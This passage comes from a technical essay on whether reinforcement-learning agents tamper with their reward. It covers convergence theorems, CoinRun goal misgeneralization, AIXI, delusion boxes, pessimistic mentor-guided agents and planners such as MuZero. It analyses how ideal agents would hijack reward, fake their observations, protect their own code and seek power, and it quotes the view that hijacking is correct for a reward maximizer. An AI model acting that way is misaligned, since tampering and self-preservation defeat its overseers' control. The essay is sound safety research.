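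A real policy is a neural network, in which the same weights affect many actions. Training a robot to grasp small objects might also make it more likely to press a button, even if it had never pressed anything, and the table's arithmetic can't be used to predict that change.

### What the convergence theorems require

According to some theorems, a policy-gradient method does end up with the best policy, which in the example means pressing the button. Turner dismissed convergence theorems as irrelevant to real agents, even in spirit, because an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. The policy-gradient theorems are a good test of that dismissal because they concern the methods his essay is about.

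Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients, the softmax policy converges to the best action. After $t$ updates, its expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the rewards in the example must be divided by 10. Then $c$ is at most one in a million, and the bound is uninformative for at least the first trillion updates. The actual wait is shorter, at about 13 billion exact updates before pressing becomes the dominant action, according to a rough calculation at the same step size of 0.04. For much of that time the probability of pressing falls, reaching about one in four billion, because the probability of tidying rises.

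In their demonstration, Mei and colleagues used three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at a probability of 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped those probabilities, the policy moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

The theorem for tasks with many situations requires training to start in every possible situation with positive probability. Mei and colleagues give an example in which training without this condition settles permanently on a worse policy. For the robot, the condition would include starting with its hand already on the button. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that even with exact gradients and a favourable start, the number of updates needed to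 converge can grow at least exponentially with how far ahead the rewards lie.

Exact gradients are also unavailable in practice, because computing one requires the reward for every action, including those the agent has never taken. A real algorithm has only the actions its policy samples, and this can change the outcome. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) considers a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 under natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update. With some baselines, the agent has a positive probability of picking the worse action forever. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) traces such failures to how quickly an algorithm commits to an action it keeps sampling.

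Ordinary REINFORCE does better. Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023) that it converges to the best action from sampled rewards alone when the agent faces the same single choice over and over. It needs no special exploration rule, because the updates prevent any action's probability from shrinking faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of choices made so far. The sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$ grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. But the sum reaches only about 21 after a billion terms, so those tries can be very rare. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any step size, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends it to policies that compute their scores from features of the actions. Both still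 concern repeated single choices, which are far from the problems deep networks are trained on.

Turner is therefore right that these theorems do not show that a real robot will learn to press its button, but his stated reason is weaker. The theorem for sampled rewards does not require an agent to set out to try everything, and pressing a button would not kill a robot. In a simulation, developers can also restart an agent after any disaster. The robot is protected because pressing is rare compared with the number of trials, but training runs can be very long. At a fixed probability of one in a million, an agent would press the button about 200 times in 200 million trials, a typical length for the experiments described next. In the example, the probability falls as tidying takes over, so the expected number of presses in those 200 million trials drops to about 0.2. Developers often counteract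 this narrowing with an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for unpredictable behaviour, which helps agents discover better strategies and would also help them discover the button.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The arithmetic does not determine what a policy learns when it earns high reward in the ordinary way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy in a new situation competently pursues something that merely coincided with reward during training. Their best-known example is CoinRun, the video game Ringer discussed.

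The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the level, and 0 for everything else. The researchers trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The policy saw the pixels of the current frame and had no memory. In test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

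An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, so a success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that randomly alternated between three rightward movements. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

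CoinRun supports Turner's point that reward alone does not determine what a policy pursues. It is much weaker evidence that agents will not seek reward, because the coin was the only way to get reward in the game and the network had no apparent means of learning what reward is.

A further test by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on reward seeking. PPO trains a value function, or critic, alongside the policy, and here the two shared most of a network. The critic assigned the highest value to positions just left of the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. A policy that followed its critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The policy did not act on the prediction of reward, a mistaken one, that the same network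 contained.

In other environments, agents learned different substitutes for the intended goal. A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line, then offered a yellow gem or a red line, chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In a third game, only opening chests brought reward, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them, including those it did not need, before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

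More varied training often fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere in a level.

The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute required different behavior. In two of the games, standard training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 percent. In the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. They also proved that a small share can fail. Suppose the total reward in each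 level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behavior in a fraction $\alpha$ of levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then has an average reward at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within $\alpha$ of the best possible average reward, it can stop at this one.

These results weaken Finnveden's argument that small, persistent gaps between reward and task would favour a policy that aims at reward. In both cases, a policy could earn slightly more by following reward where it differed from a simpler goal. In the mazes, gaps of several percent were sometimes too small to make the policy abandon the simpler goal, though in CoinRun 2 percent was mostly enough. Small networks in toy games are a poor guide to how large the gap would have to be for a far more capable system.

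Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy in which an adversary chooses the training levels where the policy's reward falls furthest short of the best achievable. This concentrates training on the levels where pursuing a wrong goal loses the most reward. In theory, it rules out goal misgeneralization within the range of levels the adversary can use. In practice, it helped in most cases, and the most advanced version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. The method assumes that the reward is reliable in the levels the adversary finds. If one of those levels had a button within reach that gave a reward of 10, a robot that kept tidying would fall far short of the best achievable reward, and the adversary would keep returning it to that level until it learned to press the button. The method can therefore make tampering more likely, because it ties the policy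 more closely to its reward.

### Cohen's reading of these failures

Cohen thinks the CoinRun agent failed to keep more than one hypothesis about its goal open. He told Hear This Idea that, in a version of the game with a star in place of the coin, an agent in a new level should not be certain whether its goal is to go right or to reach the star. It should try whichever seems more plausible and immediately adjust its behaviour based on the result. He acknowledged that the agent might not have been able to do this in the actual experiments, if it did not see its reward during the test. He thinks this only shows that agents that see no reward once deployed will be of limited use in some contexts. He also expects an agent to be limited in what it can do if it becomes certain of one hypothesis that its past experience could not distinguish from another.

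Armstrong and colleagues' agent gives this some support. Their algorithm received no reward in the new levels, but used images from them to construct two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two collected the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. When a person chose the correct candidate and the agent trained on it further, the figure rose to 71.70 percent. Pursuing both goals did improve performance, but policy-gradient training had not produced this behavior by itself, and it took a separate algorithm designed for the purpose.

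Training on varied levels also solved CoinRun, even though the agent observed no reward during the test. A policy can therefore perform well in new situations with a goal fixed during training, provided that training included enough situations to instill the right goal. Cohen's point is stronger for tasks whose goal changes in ways the developers could not have covered in advance, such as his series of unfamiliar video games.

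The CoinRun agent may also not have had a hypothesis to be certain of. It ran through a wall that its own critic valued highly. It had learned what to do in the situations it met, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it represented any hypothesis about where reward comes from.

### The four questions

A policy of this kind need not choose actions by predicting their consequences. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so training gave actions credit for rewards roughly a thousand steps later. The policy can learn habits that lead to those later rewards without predicting anything when it acts. A large enough network might still learn to plan internally, and neither REINFORCE nor PPO prevents this.

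The policy also receives no goal-information while acting, unless its designers include some in its observations. Suppose that a policy without memory slips a piece of paper marked 1 between the magic box and the camera during training. The reward of 1 goes to the training algorithm, which makes the policy more likely to do the same again. The result is stored only as a change in the weights. After training, developers commonly freeze the weights. Rewards then no longer reach the policy, even if a program still computes them, so a policy without memory can't learn anything by repeating the paper test.

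The policy can do everything it was trained to do without any hypothesis about reward, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether it takes the proximal model seriously. The training algorithm has no such hypothesis either, but it reinforces whatever action preceded the number it receives as reward, including tampering.

Whether the policy would choose reward without doing the task therefore depends mainly on what it did in training. A robot that never pressed the button was never directly reinforced for pressing it, but one that pressed it often enough would probably learn to prefer the button to the trash, and in that situation it would meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. With its weights frozen, though, it would keep pressing after someone cut the wire. It would also have no reason to guard the button from people unless guarding it had earned reward in training too.

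## AIXI and other agents defined to maximize reward

Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the 2022 argument, introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI has to predict reward to choose any action, whereas a policy trained with REINFORCE may never represent reward at all. It starts with no knowledge of its environment, considers every environment a computer could simulate, and plans perfectly. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the calculation would never finish. Turner and Cohen both expect AIXI to seize control of its reward, but they disagree about whether real agents will resemble it.

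### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the agent in one line. With $t$ for the current step and $m$ for the last step of the agent's life, its next action is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_t + \dots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are the action, observation and reward at each step. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

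The last sum contains the agent's beliefs. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and $q$ is a program for it. Given the agent's actions, the program prints a sequence of observations and rewards, so each program is a complete hypothesis about the environment. The sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by the particular future the agent is considering. AIXI learns by permanently excluding programs that get an observation wrong.

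Each program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction and favors simple explanations.

The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. The operators to its left alternate between maximizing and averaging. The agent picks an action, averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, picks the best next action for each of them, and so on to step $m$. A chess program searches in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, whereas AIXI averages over what the environment might do.

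This alternation makes experiments valuable to AIXI. Suppose it considers holding a paper marked 1 in front of the camera. In the next maximization, it would choose to keep the paper there if the reward turned out to be 1, or to put it away and go back to work if the reward was still 0.4. An agent that had to fix all its actions in advance couldn't use the result. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for when to explore, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as solving that problem implicitly.

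AIXI meets the goal assumption by definition. Its only goal is to maximize the sum of rewards in the square bracket, and it receives those rewards as part of its observations. Experience changes which programs remain in the last sum, but not the bracket. No training algorithm adjusts what AIXI pursues, so Turner's account of how training might give an agent some other goal doesn't apply to it.

### When a test of the proximal model pays

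Whether AIXI takes the proximal model seriously is not part of its definition. That depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose that the shortest program for the proximal model is $k$ bits longer than the shortest one for the distal model, that both reproduce the agent's whole history, and that no other programs matter. The weight of the proximal model is then

$$\frac{2^{-k}}{1 + 2^{-k}} = \frac{1}{1+2^k}$$

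Suppose also that honest work keeps the number on the magic box at 0.9. If the proximal model is true, a paper marked 1 would bring an extra 0.1 of reward per step. The test interrupts the agent's work and costs one unit of reward in total. With $n$ steps left afterwards, the test has a positive expected payoff when

$$\frac{0.1\,n}{1+2^k} > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad n > 10\,(1+2^k)$$

| Extra bits $k$ | Weight of the proximal model | Remaining steps needed for the test to pay | Remaining time needed, at ten steps per second |
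|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 percent | 330 | 33 seconds |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 10 million | 12 days |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 11 trillion | 35,000 years |

Three of Cohen's six assumptions correspond to parts of this calculation. Assumption 2, about rational learning, holds automatically because AIXI's formula includes the calculation. Assumption 3, about inductive bias, requires $k$ to be small enough, and Assumption 4, about experiments, requires the test to give up little enough reward. The agent's horizon also matters. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead and would not run the test even at $k = 5$.

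The first two rows seem to support Cohen, because an agent with two weeks left to run would find the test worthwhile even if it put the odds against the proximal model at a million to one. But the last row shows how quickly this changes, and forty bits is only enough to store five letters of plain text. Cohen's argument that the proximal model needs only a little extra information therefore requires that amount to be very small, at least if the test means giving up a whole unit of reward.

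However, the test could give up much less reward. A test that gives up a thousandth as much needs only a thousandth as many remaining steps to be worthwhile, which offsets about ten bits. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen points out that saying an experiment must give up a lot of reward means claiming that none of the agent's options would give up less. He doubts that human operators could rule out every low-sacrifice experiment for a very advanced agent. This is a good point about an agent with a camera and a wide range of actions, but it is weaker for an agent that can only make chess moves.

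The value of $k$ also depends on what the agent has seen. It is large for Cohen's chess agent and much smaller for an agent that already knows about offices and cameras. For the second agent, $k$ could be negative, since a program may need more bits to specify how good the world is than to specify what a camera picks up. At $k = 0$, the test is worthwhile if more than 20 steps remain.

Finally, $k$ depends on the choice of universal computer $U$, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* allows any "reasonable" choice, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that there is a valid prior under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy possible. This prior gives most of the weight to worlds where any departure from a chosen behaviour brings zero reward forever. With a prior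 like that, AIXI would leave the paper alone, even though it plans perfectly and maximizes only reward.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can alleviate such failures. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example with $k = 5$, the agent would draw the proximal model about once in 33 tries and put the paper in front of the camera whether or not the expected gain in reward justified the test. Adding exploration to make up for a bad prior can therefore also remove a protection against tampering.

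### The delusion box

Hutter once doubted that AIXI would tamper with its reward. In 2012 he asked how a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain would behave if people let it loose in society. On whether it would take drugs, by which he meant hacking its reward system, he answered "likely no", because the robot would die and lose its long-term reward. But he thought it would likely manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward, and on drugs he referred readers to a 2011 paper that had reached a different conclusion.

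In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave agents modelled on AIXI a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite what the environment sends before it reaches the agent's sensors. They compared four agents that plan in the same way but differ in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | Would it use the delusion box? |
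|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Observed reward | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out hypotheses | Not consistently, because a signal it wrote itself teaches it little |

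For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a delusion box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

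$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

With an average reward of 0.9, this threshold is 91 percent. In the earlier example, a probability of 3 percent was enough to justify a test. The threshold is higher here because Ring and Orseau compare using the box with not using it, and do not let the agent try it and then stop using it. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as necessary, and a test that sacrifices little reward is one way to gain that confidence.

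The goal-seeking agent matters to the dispute with Turner because it receives no reward signal. Its goal is a condition on its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the real task takes ten steps and the agent could use the box to fake the right observations in three, it will do so once it thinks there is more than a 0.8 percent chance that it has a box. This supports Cohen's broad definition of goal-information, since an agent can tamper with any observation that it treats as success. But Ring and Orseau call their results statements supported by arguments, and they don't claim to have proved all of them.

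They also consider agents that can die, meaning that the environment can overwrite their code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Once the delusion box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, only a change to the agent itself can reduce its reward. This answers Hutter's point about drugs, since an agent that protects itself while tampering doesn't lose its long-term reward. It is also an early version of Cohen's fortress, though the simplified case doesn't show how much energy or territory such an agent would seek.

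The reinforcement-learning agent also has a practical advantage over the other two agents that use the box. It needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can keep watching the rest of the world for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, and they become less able to notice threats as they get better at deceiving themselves.

Hutter later changed his position. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) call reward hijacking "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". They conclude that nobody can make AIXI do arbitrary tasks, because it eventually hijacks its reward.

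### Agents that value something other than a signal

The knowledge-seeking agent shows that ideal planning does not by itself lead to tampering, but few people have a use for an agent that seeks only surprise. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) looked for a more useful agent that would also avoid the delusion box. His agent infers a model of the environment from its history and computes utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy there, so a false report that they were happy would not give him what he wants.

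Hibbard gave an example with an environment of three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and gains utility by correctly guessing the third. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that at each step there is a 1 percent chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent can replace its observations with any others, but Hibbard proved that it won't, because it would lose track of these random changes and its guesses would drift towards 50 percent accuracy. If its utility were instead a reward for each correct guess, the agent would alter its observations to show itself the reward.

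Hibbard acknowledges that the example has limits. It is one of two worked cases, not a general theorem. In a fully predictable environment, the agent would have no reason to keep watching once it had learned the rule. The designers also have to describe what they value before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match something in that model. "The variable you can't see" is easy to match, but "John Smith is healthy", another of Hibbard's examples, is harder. In a short summary of the approach, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he adds that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading, since it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

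Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent should learn what to value. His value learner is uncertain which utility function is the right one and treats its experience as evidence. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, the agent considers every possible future history $h$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

where $u$ ranges over possible utility functions. It judges each future by the utility functions that would seem right if that future came about. Take a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to either a customer's home or their workplace. If a message from the customer counts as evidence, and the workplace is closer, a drone with a badly designed rule for evidence could gain by forging a message that names the workplace.

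A better rule would ignore forged messages, but Cohen's argument applies even then. One possible utility function values the sandwich reaching the customer, and another values the record the drone uses to tell whether it did. If all the evidence comes through that record, no observation can refute the second function. So Dewey's agent, though it has no fixed reward signal, still depends on goal-information, much like the idealized agent that Cohen and colleagues studied in 2022. Hibbard's agent avoids the problem because its designers decide in advance what it values. Cohen thinks that designers cannot write down a good enough model of the real world for an agent to use, but Hibbard's designers need only a description that picks out the right part of a model the agent has learned.

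### Reward maximizers that do not take over

Even an agent that maximizes reward and considers the proximal model can be safe in theory. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define one that plans for the worst. It ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until together they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its beliefs. It then follows the policy whose expected reward is highest in whichever of those models is worst for that policy:

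$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models the agent keeps, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. Such an agent would explore too little to become competent, so it has a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose actions for it. It lets the mentor choose when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every action could lead to zero reward.

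Suppose that nobody has ever covered the camera. One of the agent's models matches the true world exactly until someone covers it, and predicts zero reward forever after. No past observation counts against this model. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to keep it, the worst-case reward for the paper test is zero, and the agent will do something else or ask its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove a general version of this result. For any event that a program in a suitable class can detect, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the designers don't know what the event is.

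This agent violates Assumption 2 because it does not weigh what it might learn against what the test would cost. The possibility of a very bad outcome is enough to stop it. In the theorem, the chance of failure is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial weight on the true world and $c_E$ is the weight of the doom-predicting model relative to it. If the doom model is 20 bits longer and the agent starts out almost certain of the true world, keeping the chance of failure below 1 percent requires a $\beta$ within about one hundred-millionth of 1. That is extreme pessimism, and a less well-informed agent would need even more.

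Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while asking for help ever more rarely. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the theorem limiting novel events restricts beneficial ones as well as harmful ones, and it gives no protection against anything the mentor does first. For example, if the mentor once covers the camera and a high reward follows, that refutes the doom model.

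Nobody can run this agent in a complex world, and Cohen and Hutter offer it to inspire practical approximations. In his essay, Cohen gave a 40 percent chance that Assumption 2 would fail for at least 40 percent of very advanced agents built without his argument in mind. One reason is that developers already penalize some agents for straying from human behaviour, which could have a similar effect by accident. He expects this penalty to become much less useful once agents are generally better than humans.

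The 2019 paper instead proposes shortening the agent's horizon. Its agent, BoMAI, is the one in the sealed room that Cohen offers as an exception to his fifth assumption. It maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so any power it gained outside would come too late to affect them. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would carry on with its task even if it knew how to take over the world. Cohen's conclusion therefore does not follow from reward maximization alone, but also depends on his other assumptions.

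### Ideal agents that learn instead of planning

AIXI's exhaustive planning makes it look very different from the systems people train, but two related agents rely more on learning. One is Self-AIXI, which Hutter and several colleagues defined in 2023. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments but does not search through all its possible future actions. Instead, it uses its past behaviour to predict how it will behave, and picks the action that would earn the most reward if that prediction were right. Under certain conditions, it eventually performs as well as AIXI.

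*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment. It has hypotheses about the return (the total reward that follows an action in a given situation) and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. It can check a prediction only after those rewards have arrived.

AIQI has no hypothesis about cameras or boxes as such. But if one of its better-supported hypotheses predicted a high return from covering the camera, AIQI would have the same reason to cover it that the proximal model gives AIXI. Turner limited his objection to model-free policy-gradient methods. AIQI is also model-free, but it chooses actions by the reward it predicts, so the lack of a world model can't by itself explain why the trash robot is indifferent to its button. The robot is indifferent because its policy can select actions without using any prediction of reward.

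### Whether AIXI is relevant to real agents

Turner's main reply is that reinforcement learning does not turn any real system into AIXI as it improves it. A theoretical argument against this relies on *universal intelligence*, a proposed measure of an agent's average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, so one might conclude that agents must become more like AIXI as they become more intelligent.

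That conclusion depends on the measure counting reward however the agent obtains it. In any environment where tampering increases reward, an agent that refuses to tamper scores lower. Developers grade agents on particular tasks, usually in settings where tampering is difficult, so an agent could excel at all of those tasks and still have a mediocre score for universal intelligence. The measure also depends on the choice of prior, and under the strange prior described earlier, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. So the mathematics of AIXI does not show that competent agents in general will resemble it.

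Cohen's own argument is about what competence requires. On Twitter, he challenged his critics with the example of an agent that gets 50 plays of each unfamiliar video game. He argued that on the first play, the agent has to test ideas about where reward comes from. His critics answered that humans start with expectations about what counts as success and adjust them to the game. Cohen replied that this is the same thing, since an agent that treats reward as evidence of success and then does whatever brings success is deliberately optimizing reward. He added that an agent that had found this strategy useful in new games should at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there too.

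The reply is right about the games, since an agent that learns each game from its score does treat the score as goal-information. But the critics' point about expectations concerns $k$. A person playing a new game gives almost no weight to the idea that success means editing the score in the computer's memory, and this doesn't hurt their play, because none of the games offers a way to edit it. Skill at unfamiliar games therefore shows that an agent learns its goal from reward, but not that it takes the proximal model seriously. It also doesn't show that the agent would use the same strategy in everything else it does. For example, an agent with a settled interest in putting trash away might use the score to learn a game but ignore the button on its trainer's desk.

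Turner's claim is also too sweeping in one respect, because people have built working approximations of AIXI. The most powerful one that Hutter described in 2012, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a data-compression method, which predicts observations and rewards, with a search algorithm that had been very successful in computer Go. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. Turner's own test is how much of an agent's computation is search while it is choosing an action, and by that test MC-AIXI-CTW is close to AIXI. Its good behaviour in those games is weak evidence of how a stronger version would behave in the real world, because none of the games gave it a way to reach the machinery that issued its reward.

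## Planning agents: AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer

Like AIXI, a planning program compares actions by predicting their consequences. Practical planning programs examine only a small share of the possible futures and use neural networks to estimate the rest. AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer, all built by researchers at Google DeepMind, do this in different ways. Whether a planner would tamper with its reward depends on the number it uses to compare futures, which in these three systems is not simply the reward.

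### What each system maximizes

AlphaZero (2017) plays chess, shogi and Go. Its programmers gave it the rules, so it knows exactly which position follows each move. Before each real move it simulates many lines of play, and at each position $s$ in a line it follows the move with the highest score:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average estimated result of the simulated lines that took move $a$ from this position, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The second term encourages exploration by favouring moves that a policy network rates highly ($P$) and that the search has rarely tried ($N$ counts visits), and $c$ sets the term's weight. When a line reaches a new position, a learned value function estimates how the game would end from there. If the line reaches checkmate, AlphaZero uses the actual result. After the search,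 AlphaZero plays a move that was visited often, usually the most visited one. Training adjusts the value function to match the results of games AlphaZero plays against itself.

MuZero (2019) does without the rules. It encodes what it observes as an internal state, and learns to predict the next internal state and the reward $\hat r$ that each action would bring. A simulated line of $l$ steps gets the score

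$$G = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1}\hat r_l + \gamma^l \hat v_l$$

where $\hat v_l$ is the learned value of the state at the end of the line. $Q$ is now the average of $G$ over the lines that took an action. Gumbel MuZero, a 2022 revision that needs fewer simulations, chooses its real action from a set of candidates by maximizing $g(a) + \text{logit}(a) + \sigma(\hat q(a))$. Here $g$ is random noise for exploration, the logit is the policy network's score for the action, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function of the searched value $\hat q$. MuZero's internal states don't have to resemble the screen or the board. They only have to support good predictions of reward, value and the search's own choices.

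Dreamer does its planning before it acts. It learns a world model, which predicts future observations and rewards, and trains a policy on sequences that the world model imagines. In DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, these sequences are about 15 steps long, and each step has the score

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is the predicted probability that the episode continues, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score relies on further imagined rewards instead of the value function. The policy update is a form of REINFORCE that uses predicted rewards in place of real ones. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the policy, $a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, without maximizing anything. Dreamer 4, also from 2025, keeps this arrangement. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from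 recordings of human play, without playing the game during training.

### Issued reward, predicted reward and fixed scoring rules

A planner could compare futures by the reward that the training process will actually issue. It could instead use a learned prediction of that reward, as MuZero and Dreamer do, or apply a fixed scoring rule to the states it imagines, as AlphaZero does when a simulated game ends in checkmate.

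The magic box example illustrates how they differ. Suppose the box displays 0.4, and doing the task as intended would raise the number to 0.9. The agent could instead hold a paper marked 1 in front of the camera, or rewrite the software to output 1 whatever the camera records.

| What the planner maximizes | Score for honest work | Score for the paper | Score for rewriting the software |
|---|---|---|---|
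| Reward that will be issued | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction learned from past rewards | About 0.9 | Depends on generalization | Depends on generalization |
| Fixed rule that reads the imagined camera image | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Fixed rule that reads the imagined state of the world | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A capable planner that accurately forecast the issued reward would therefore tamper with it, with no preference between methods. A fixed reward rule removes the reason to rewrite the reward software, because the planner would judge the resulting future by its current rule. But if that rule reads a camera image, putting a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera would still work.

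The learned prediction is harder to classify, because past rewards fit the distal and proximal models equally well. A predictor that works from camera images would probably score the paper highly, because the image contains a 1. Rewriting the software leaves the image unchanged, so there is no such basis for a high score. But if the agent accidentally rewrites the software once and training continues, the high reward enters the data and the predictor can learn from it. More accurate reward predictions would then give tampering a higher score.

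MuZero and Dreamer each have a single learned model and explore mainly by adding randomness to their choices. Unlike AIXI, they don't calculate the value of testing between hypotheses, so nothing in their formulas rewards a deliberate test of the proximal model. As designed, they don't meet Assumption 2, about rational learning. They could still tamper if they stumbled on a way to do it, or if the predictor already gave tampering a high score.

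### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues call the fixed-rule approach current-reward-function optimization, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Write $\Theta_t$ for the parameters of the reward function in use at time $t$, and $S_t$ for the state of the world. A standard agent planning at time $k$ maximizes the first of these sums, and a current-reward-function agent maximizes the second:

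$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Changing $\Theta_t$ in the future can raise the first sum directly. It can affect the second only by changing what the agent later does.

Their example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the values. With two rocks and one diamond available, an agent with both values set to +1 would collect 3 per step, compared with 2 for the rocks under the original function and 1 for the diamond after the user's correction. The standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

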